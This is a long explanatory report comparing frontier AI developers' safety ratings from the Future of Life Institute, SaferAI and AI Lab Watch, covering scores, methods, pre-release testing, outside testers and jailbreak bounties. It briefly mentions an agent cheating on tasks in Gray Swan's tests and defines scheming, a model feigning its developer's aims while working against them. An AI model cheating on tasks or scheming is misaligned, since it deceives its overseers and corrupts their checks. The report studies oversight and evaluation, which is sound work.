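The grades in this domain combine benchmark results with evidence of real-world harm. On the benchmarks, which put the same prompts to every model, Anthropic and OpenAI did best and Alibaba did better than the reviewers expected. Reviewers marked companies down for harm, citing lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over users who killed themselves, a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety, and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors. A company with hundreds of millions of users will face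 more lawsuits than one with few, even if their products are equally safe, so this evidence probably favors smaller companies. The benchmarks mostly test a chatbot's answers, and an agent can behave quite differently. When Gray Swan tested models as agents in late 2026, Z.ai's was among the worst for cheating on tasks, according to iAfrica, despite the company's respectable C-.

### Movement between editions

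The first edition covered six companies, and the institute has added others since, so only a few companies have a long series of scores. The last two editions are easier to compare because the Summer 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The Winter 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's page for that edition.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
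|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |

Meta is the only company that improved. Among these eight, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19, entirely because the lowest score fell. Even without DeepSeek, whose models had slipped behind, the gap grew from 1.69 to 2.01. Cumming had already announced in the headline of the winter edition's press release that the top performers were widening the gap, so the trend seems to be more than a few months old.

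The three leaders' overall scores hardly changed, but their grades in individual domains did. Anthropic rose one step in current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, but fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and from A- to B+ in information sharing. Its higher grade for frameworks is surprising, because between the two editions it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". The panel also credited the new version with more detailed thresholds, a responsible officer and outside reviews, which evidently counted for more. A reader who considers the pause pledge the most important part of a safety framework would have lowered Anthropic's grade.

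xAI got worse in four domains and stayed at F in the other two. Its largest drop was in information sharing, from C to D, and its governance grade went from D to F. Meta improved in four domains, most of all in information sharing, from D- to D+. It lost ground in current harms.

The fall in the Chinese companies' grades is harder to interpret. None of the three had a safety framework in either edition, so none can have lost points by withdrawing one. Z.ai answered the survey both times, yet its risk assessment grade went from D+ to F. Perhaps the reviewers expected more of companies whose models had become more capable. The panel also changed, and different reviewers can grade the same facts differently. The winter edition had eight reviewers and the summer edition had seven, one of them new.

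### How firm the numbers are

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and publishes only the averages, so outsiders can't work out how much the reviewers disagreed or put an error range on each score. It also doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain.

Rough bounds are still possible. If one of five reviewers lowers a company's grade by a full letter in one of the six domains, its overall score falls by 1/(5 × 6), or about 0.03. OpenAI's score fell by that much between the editions, which took it from C+ to C, so one reviewer's change of mind in one domain could have caused the drop. A change that small could also have decided the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores differ by 0.01.

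Reviewer error is much less likely to explain the larger gaps. To erase Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI, every reviewer would have to be wrong by about one step (giving a B- where a C+ was due, for example) in every domain and in the same direction. Erasing the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta would take errors of two steps. If the reviewers were all too pessimistic, they would lower every company's grades, which would affect the letters more than the gaps between companies. The division between the top three and the rest therefore probably reflects a real difference in the evidence the panel saw.

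The more serious weakness is that the panel's evidence depended on what companies chose to publish. In risk assessment, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F because there was almost nothing to grade. The institute's sheets describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests for biological weapons at length, but the entry for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral is "Not Mentioned". A company that ran careful tests and kept them private would get the same F as a company that ran none. In governance, reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

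Nondisclosure is still some evidence of weak safety practice, because a company with good test results has every reason to show them. Customers and governments can't rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen. The ranking also depends little on information sharing, the domain that rewards openness most directly. If that domain is left out and the other five published letter grades are averaged, the order of the nine companies stays the same except that Alibaba Cloud passes Z.ai. But the other domains also depend on disclosure, to a lesser degree, and recalculating the grades can't remove that dependence.

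Well-protected and poorly protected companies may publish equally little about their security, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so silence is not evidence of poor security. The institute admits that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but testing whether a model can break into computers does not show whether thieves can break in and copy the model. Written promises about security count under safety frameworks, but the grades barely reflect actual security, one of the areas where a careless developer could do most damage. The institute also cannot check what companies say about themselves. For instance, the claim that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework comes from Anthropic's own survey answer.

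The reviewers also seem to have applied the new indicator on military use unevenly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all seek defence work, but the reviewers explicitly counted it only against Anthropic, which had entered the field early. They objected to a reported link between its models and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the system. Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract as a result.

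Two indicators under information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the survey, and the other is whether its people endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organized the statement, but the grading sheet describes it only as an open letter backed by a broad coalition. Scoring companies on whether they support the scorer's campaign is hard to defend, even for someone who agrees with the campaign.

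The effect on the scores is small, however. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, full marks instead of zero on one of them would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. This is at most a third of Meta's gain and an eighth of xAI's loss. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, is the only head of a rated company who signed the statement. Yet the company got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. Anthropic got the highest grade although its leaders didn't sign. The survey probably affects scores more through the information companies provide in it. Meta, for example, may have gained in governance because it could explain its internal policies to the institute.

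The report also contains some clear errors. Its results chapter gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard gives it a C. The summary of the method refers to eight companies but lists nine. The survey has 35 questions in the text and 34 in the table of contents, and the grading sheets list DeepSeek's current model as V4 in one place and V3.2 in another. The statement that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety is true but strange, since the best grade there is a D+. Newspapers have added other errors. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swaps two companies' ranks, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. None of this changes a score, but the confusion over DeepSeek's model is awkward because the index is supposed to grade each company's current flagship.

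### Open models and Chinese rules

Mistral made the sharpest public objection. It complained that the index overlooks the controls that customers add to open models, and it told the news agency AFP that the institute had designed its criteria for closed models (story carried by Boursorama as *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). Mistral added that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Tegmark replied that he had expected more from a European company, and that the institute had contacted Mistral many times without getting an answer to its survey.

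Most of the 37 indicators apply to developers of both open and closed models, though some fit closed models better. A developer that releases its weights cannot stop people from removing the safeguards by further training, and nobody can publish the instructions that thousands of separate businesses give to their copies. Mistral could still test a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, protect employees who raise concerns, and publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The case for testing before release is stronger for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release many open-weight models, and all three finished above Mistral.

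Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, disagrees with the argument that customers will add their own controls. He told reporters that a business hosting an open model itself wants to know that the model "has reasonable alignment built in" by default, according to iAfrica. Mistral's poor benchmark results are relevant to such businesses. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September 2026 that the American debate about AI safety was a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down, according to Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*. The panel had already faulted Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI.

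The Future of Life Institute asks whether its index suits Western companies better than Chinese ones. American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies answer to a regulator, and the institute writes that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow rules that are still in draft. It therefore gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, with a summary for each domain. National rules require companies to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launch and label AI-generated content. The penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and prison. Nominally voluntary technical standards also have force, because regulators use them to judge compliance with the binding rules. A Chinese company may therefore make fewer public pledges because it has less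 need for them.

The reviewers gave credit for China's rules, and the institute says the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. But the rules mainly concern unlawful content and contain little about the dangers that safety frameworks address. When the reviewers graded risk assessment, no binding national rule in China explicitly dealt with frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but the evaluations it would require focus on cyberattacks. The duty to report incidents concerns illegal output, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a model that escaped its developer's control.

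National rules that apply to all three Chinese companies can't explain why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek. Reviewers gave the two higher scorers some credit for having dedicated safety teams. One indicator, a reporting scheme run by the G7, is effectively out of reach for all three companies because China isn't in the G7. If the indicators in that domain had equal weight, full marks on this one would add less than a tenth of a point to each company's score. DeepSeek would rise from 0.47 to about 0.54, which is still an F.

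## SaferAI's ratings and whether the raters agree

SaferAI, which is based in France, explains its scores in much more detail than the Future of Life Institute does. Its researchers read only each company's safety framework and score it against a fixed checklist. For each item, they publish the score, the passage it is based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. But companies get no credit for anything they do that isn't in the framework.

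### Scoring a framework

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers whether a company looks for all the ways its models could do serious harm, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results would show that a model has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and continued monitoring. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

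SaferAI adapted its criteria from older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Its ideal company sets a numerical limit on the risk it will accept, for example less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The company then sets if-then thresholds, as most frameworks do, and explains why the safeguards required at each threshold keep the risk under the limit. None of the twelve companies has stated such a limit. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI uses more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but neither says what probability of that harm it would accept.

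Scores on each criterion can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject decently but leaves important gaps, and 100% only if its coverage is exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored three of the groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies.

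One of SaferAI's criteria is how often a company promises to repeat its tests. A model can become more dangerous after its developer has tested it, because people find better ways to draw out its abilities or connect it to new tools. SaferAI therefore looks for retesting at set intervals of both time and growth in training compute, with reasons for the intervals. Anthropic was the only company to name both triggers and got 100%. Naver, which promised new tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, got 90%. Microsoft got 75% for promising to retest at least every six months, G42 and Magic got 50%, and Google DeepMind got 10%. The other six, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, got 0%.

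This criterion makes up 25% of the score for monitoring a model's abilities, which is 40% of the score for monitoring in general, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

Going from 0% to 100% on this criterion therefore adds 1.25 points to a company's overall score. That is slightly more than Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI, so OpenAI could have matched Anthropic's overall score by copying its timetable. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic, 90% to 75%, on a neighbouring criterion, which rates how thoroughly a company says it will draw out a model's abilities when it tests.

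### The scores

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
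| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

When SaferAI released an earlier round of ratings in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies that advertise their safety, like Anthropic, were far from having strong risk management. That is true by SaferAI's standard, but SaferAI calls the standard aspirational and says low scores may be natural in such a young industry. Comparing the companies' scores is therefore more informative than measuring how far they fall short of 100%.

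In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI score far higher than the other developers and are almost tied with each other. OpenAI does better at identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic makes up the difference in governance. Anthropic's lead in the AI Safety Index also comes more from governance and openness than from how it assesses dangers.

xAI's scores are the most lopsided. Its framework sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best published description of its kind, and in both risk identification and risk analysis the company is above the median. But it has the lowest score of all for risk treatment. On security its framework says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", without saying what they are, and SaferAI gave this 0%. xAI explains the danger much better than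 it explains what it will do about it.

In some areas, every company scored poorly. Nine of the twelve got 0% for looking for risks outside the categories they already know, and none got more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk, but the current version doesn't have one.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculated the last row of the table by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these with its usual weights. The result, 54%, is what a company would score if it copied the strongest provision in the industry on every point. For example, the calculation uses Anthropic's 100% for retesting and G42's 90% for having a management committee dedicated to risk, where no other company scored above 25%. For describing security measures, it uses the 90% of Amazon, whose framework spends nearly three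 pages on them and names its encryption standards.

A company that adopted the best provisions from all its peers would score three times the median, so most companies could improve by copying provisions that already exist. It would score 20 points above Anthropic, the most careful company on paper, while Anthropic scores slightly less than 20 points above xAI. Anthropic would therefore raise its score slightly more by borrowing from its peers than xAI would by adopting Anthropic's whole framework.

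The gap between the median score and the ceiling is much larger in governance (20% against 75%) than in risk analysis (17% against 39%). SaferAI suggests that governance scores are low because companies haven't adopted existing practices, such as the risk committees and internal audits that banks and nuclear operators developed long ago. Risk analysis scores may be low because nobody has yet found good ways to measure the risk from a frontier model. If so, a low score in governance is stronger evidence of a company's unwillingness to act than a low score in risk analysis. FAR.AI reached a similar view of safeguards against misuse, finding that known defences existed for every weakness it identified.

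There are reasons not to take the 54% ceiling too literally. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI points out that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they promise, so they can more easily make ambitious commitments. A provision that works at G42 might not work at a company releasing a new frontier model every few months. The ceiling also uses the highest score on each criterion, so it can only stay the same or rise as SaferAI rates more companies, and it favors any scores that were too generous.

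Companies could also promise more than the ceiling reflects. On three criteria, no company scores above zero. One of these is a commitment to let outside testers write their reports without interference, which all twelve companies could make now with little effort.

### Promises and conduct

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published. SaferAI later narrowed the scope to companies' safety frameworks, because large companies publish more than small ones and because a research paper may describe something a company did only once. This change makes comparisons between companies fairer, but the scores now measure only what companies promise to do.

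A company's safety practice can be better or worse than its written framework. Anthropic described in 2022 how it searches for unexpected dangers in its models, but its framework contains no such process, so SaferAI gave it 0% on that subject. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model, although its framework said it would share test results. An earlier draft of that framework had specific thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, dropped them. SaferAI can lower a company's rating for removing a threshold, but not for keeping it in the framework and ignoring it.

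Legal risk may also distort how companies word their frameworks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A company that promises less has less to violate, even if it intends to do just as much, so vague language may become more common for reasons that have little to do with how careful companies are.

SaferAI also scores whether a provision exists, not how good it is. A company can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high, or for hiring auditors who don't know the subject.

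The method is good at catching quiet changes. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, and some of each company's scores fell. Google had named three internal councils that review safety decisions and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It also began to allow comparison with competitors' risks when justifying a release. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but now says only that it may give them uncensored versions of its publications. Someone reading only the newer documents would miss these changes, and neither company clearly justified them.

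Anthropic's score, however, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with version 3, dropping the unilateral pause. The criterion on halting development is worth 3.25 points out of 100, and Anthropic got half of them. If it lost those points and nothing else changed, its score would fall by about 1.6 points and OpenAI would narrowly take first place. Anthropic may also have gained points elsewhere, since the Future of Life Institute's panel liked the new version's more detailed thresholds. Readers who think a credible promise to stop matters more than everything else in a framework will find 3.25 points far too low.

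SaferAI has a conflict of interest in rating G42, the third-placed company, because it helped write G42's framework. It discloses this in footnotes. G42's 24% puts it above Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its governance score is second only to Anthropic's. The meaning of these scores is doubtful even if the researchers showed no favouritism, because a framework written with the checklist's creators will naturally mention the things on the checklist. The effect on the rest of the study is small. Without G42 the median would still be 18%, and the peer ceiling would fall by about a point and a half. More generally, a company can raise its score considerably through how it drafts its framework.

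The study also has some careless references. One of the papers it cites to support the claim that companies respond to public ratings is about contraceptive knowledge among teenagers in Nigeria. The scores don't depend on this, but it is an odd lapse in a study whose main selling point is that readers can check everything.

### AI Lab Watch

Raters who look beyond written frameworks include UC Berkeley, whose April 2026 risk-management assessment covers companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The most detailed alternative to the two main ratings was AI Lab Watch, a website created by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks,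 checked public information to see who had taken them, and later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch.

The 13 July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch (2025) gives overall scores of 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI, 5% for Meta, 3% each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1% for DeepSeek. It breaks these down as follows for the five companies that the other two raters also cover.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
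|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

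A model is scheming if it pretends to share its developer's aims while working against them. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should prepare to catch such models, especially ones already in use inside the company, but none of the five had done much to prepare.

AI Lab Watch's categories differ from SaferAI's in ways that affect the ranking. Published safety research counts for 14% of AI Lab Watch's total score and for nothing in SaferAI's. Google DeepMind ranks ahead of OpenAI on AI Lab Watch mostly because it publishes more research and has thought more about what it would do if dangerous abilities arrived soon. Meta also gets almost four of its five points from research. Readers who think research helps the whole field, whoever does it, will find AI Lab Watch's order more convincing, while those who care about what a company has committed to do will prefer SaferAI's.

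On his site, Stein-Perlman calls the weights and scores largely judgment calls and says he endorses "the words more than the numbers". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he describes the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, one reply was that they were much better than anything else available. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

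### Comparing the three rankings

Five companies appear in all three ratings. The table uses the index's Summer 2026 scores, with each company's rank among the five in brackets.

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) |
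| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | 5% (4) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 3% (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The index correlates at 0.9 with both SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch's, which correlate with each other at 0.7. The three raters agree on which company is better in eight of the ten possible pairs. The exceptions are OpenAI versus Google DeepMind and Google DeepMind versus Meta.

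The raters barely disagree about Google and Meta. SaferAI scores Meta only one point higher, and an average criterion is worth about 1.5 points, so raising Google from 25% to 50% on two or three criteria would erase the gap. SaferAI attributes the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, and to Google's heavier use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Those are reasons to prefer Meta's document, and SaferAI says that the various ratings measure different things.

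With only five companies, though, a high correlation can easily arise by luck. There are 120 ways to order five companies, and a rater who picked one at random would reach a correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time and 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The agreement also depends on which edition of the index is used. In the December 2025 edition, which is closer in time to the other two ratings, xAI was slightly ahead of Meta. Using those scores lowers the index's correlation with SaferAI from 0.9 to 0.7 and with AI Lab Watch from 0.9 to 0.8. The three raters then agree on the order of seven of the ten pairs of companies. Anthropic is first in every version, and every rater puts OpenAI above both Meta and xAI.

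Raters who share sources will agree more than independent ones would. The Future of Life Institute organizes its evidence on safety frameworks by SaferAI's criteria, so one of its six domains partly repeats SaferAI's assessment. Averaging the letter grades in the other five domains gives the same order, so this overlap doesn't explain the result. More seriously, all three raters work mainly from what companies publish, so their agreement can't correct for the index's bias against companies that keep their precautions private.

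The raters' agreement on the order of the companies mostly disappears for the risk of losing control of a model. For measures that would give positive evidence that a dangerous model won't act against its developer, SaferAI gave OpenAI 30%, Google DeepMind 22%, Anthropic 14%, Meta 8% and xAI 0%. For preventing scheming, AI Lab Watch gives Google 8%, Anthropic 3% and the other three 2% each. The index gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, with Google just behind. The three raters disagree about which company is best prepared, but they all rate every company's preparation as poor. This fits the view that much of the risk from very advanced AI is common to all developers, at least as far as published plans show.

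### Why the scores can't measure the size of the gap

Anthropic's score is about 4 times xAI's on the index, about 2 times on SaferAI's scale and 9 times on AI Lab Watch's. Averaging these ratios would not show that Anthropic is five times safer, because each ratio depends on where the rater set zero. If the Future of Life Institute gave one point for an F, two for a D and so on, every company's score would rise by one and the ranking would stay the same, but Anthropic's score would be only 2.2 times xAI's.

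AI Lab Watch's ratio is also sensitive to small changes because xAI's score is so close to zero. In the last version of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman raised xAI's mark for risk assessment from 1% to 6% and made small changes elsewhere. If the weights and the categories on information sharing and planning stayed as they were in July, Anthropic's overall score would be about 28% and xAI's about 4.4%, and the ratio would drop from 9 to a little over 6. The order of the five companies would stay the same.

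Setting xAI to 0 and Anthropic to 100 on every scale shows where the other developers fall between them, regardless of each scale's zero point.

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 81 | 94 | 58 |
| Google DeepMind | 68 | 22 | 75 |
| Meta | 33 | 28 | 8 |

Even on this basis, the raters disagree about how far apart the companies are. SaferAI rates OpenAI almost equal to Anthropic, while AI Lab Watch places it only a little more than halfway from xAI to Anthropic. Google DeepMind is close to the leader on two scales and close to the bottom on the third. Only Meta stays in roughly the same position, in the lower third.

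Even if the raters agreed on the distances between companies, we wouldn't know how much the companies' risks differ, because nobody knows how a score on any of these scales translates into risk. SaferAI says explicitly that it has to assume better frameworks go with lower risk. If the chance of a disaster falls steeply with the first few basic precautions and hardly at all afterwards, xAI could be many times more dangerous than Meta, while Meta and Anthropic are nearly equal. If it falls only when a company gets almost everything right, all five could be about equally dangerous, since none is near the top of any scale.

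A ranking is enough for some decisions. A researcher choosing between job offers, or a customer choosing between similar products, can prefer the company that several raters put first without knowing how far ahead it is. Deciding whether a careful company should join a race to win it also requires knowing how much risk the company would remove, because joining has downsides to weigh against that benefit.

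## Testing before release and how well safeguards hold

The three ratings are based mostly on what companies write about their policies. Companies' reports on how they tested particular models, and outsiders' attacks on those models' safeguards, show more of what the companies actually do. Google DeepMind's testing is comparable to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but its model withstood attacks only a little better than xAI's did.

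### What the companies test for

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can enable severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected the published evaluations of each company's flagship model and sorted them into five areas.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Automating AI research | Scheming | Manipulating people |
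|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmarks only | Benchmarks only | No | Benchmarks only | Benchmarks only |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No | No | No | No | No |

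Z.ai did publish a hacking score for its GLM-5 model, but as a measure of ability and not as part of a risk assessment.

The table understates how much the depth of testing varies. For biological risk, OpenAI used nine sources of evidence, including 350 unpublished virology questions and 156 questions about laboratory protocols. It also gave the protocol questions to twelve people with PhDs, and a score of 36.4% was enough to beat four-fifths of them. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists test how much its model could help with a catastrophic weapon. They found it strong at combining published work, but weak at anything that needed a new approach and overconfident about what was feasible. xAI gave Grok public tests of biological knowledge and reported that it did about as well as the previous Grok and other companies' models. That comparison doesn't establish whether Grok is safe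 to release.

The companies also drew different conclusions from their results. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its High level for both biology and hacking. Meta judged Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and released it with safeguards that it thought reduced the risk to moderate. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could help make known weapons, and decided the model needed at least ASL-3 protections, a stricter tier of security and safeguards. Google put Gemini 3.1 Pro below the early-warning threshold for such weapons because the model's instructions for the critical stages were incomplete. In hacking, the model reached the early-warning threshold but not the level above it. Each company sets its own thresholds, so readers can't use these labels to tell which model is the most dangerous.

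Some conclusions rest on less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one standard hacking test, and GPT-5.5 reached the top of the scoring range on OpenAI's professional-level challenges, so these tests can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic based its judgment that Opus 4.7 can't replace its researchers partly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's observations of employees working with the model.

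### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. Careful testers therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. They use versions trained without refusals, give the model tools, let it reason for longer and allow repeated attempts.

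Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all tested versions with the refusals removed or reduced. The institute lists no such version among Google's own tests, although Google turned off the filters for its outside testers. OpenAI credited GPT-5.5 with solving a hacking challenge if any of twelve attempts would succeed, and Meta reported results for up to thirty attempts. In Google's tests, Gemini was significantly worse at hacking with Deep Think, its mode for longer reasoning, than without it, so longer reasoning doesn't always reveal more ability. The only method xAI reported for eliciting its models' full abilities was removing safeguards, and one reviewer called its elicitation weak.

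Test results are also less informative if the developer changes the model afterwards. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the institute that they had released the same version they last tested. Google made what it called "very minor" changes after the final tests. On its grading sheet, the institute credited Google with documenting these changes, but Google said in its survey answer that its summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them.

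### Outside testers

Four of the nine companies report letting outsiders test their flagship model before release. The testers include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are specialized private organizations, such as Apollo Research (deception), SecureBio (biological risks) and Irregular (hacking).

| Developer | Outside testers | Deepest access | Who published the findings | Finished before wide internal use? |
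|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release versions, with the model's reasoning visible | Testers after company review; Anthropic's summary | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | A version without refusals or filters | Testers after company review; excerpts and summaries by OpenAI | No |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters turned off | Google's summary | Not stated |
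| Meta | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | A version without refusals or filters | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic, which comes first in every rating, named the fewest outside testers of the four, and one reviewer described its external testing as minimal. The UK institute did examine both Opus 4.7's hacking ability and its tendency to misbehave, which is a lot for one tester. But there is no published government assessment of Opus 4.7's biological abilities, whereas CAISI checked GPT-5.5's.

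Outside testers aren't fully independent either. OpenAI and Google pay for the work, although both say payment doesn't depend on the results. OpenAI also says it has no financial ties to the two government institutes or METR. OpenAI must approve anything testers publish about the period before release. METR has published findings under this arrangement and reported that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. Google decides what its model reports say about the findings and publishes only a high-level summary. The longest continuous access either company gave a tester was two to three weeks.

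Companies can also pay outsiders to find problems. Anthropic runs a private program that offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biology test questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for AI-related vulnerabilities and abuse issues. xAI's program covers only ordinary software security and excludes the behaviour of its models. The institute praised Meta's program for covering catastrophic risks, but according to the institute's own grading sheet, the program is restricted to privacy and security issues.

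### Gaps at nearly every company

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel graded. Such a trial compares people attempting a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. The leaders have run trials on earlier models. Anthropic ran two on Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7. OpenAI hasn't reported one since GPT-5. Google's evidence comes from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It compared novices working in a real laboratory with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to novices with only the internet.

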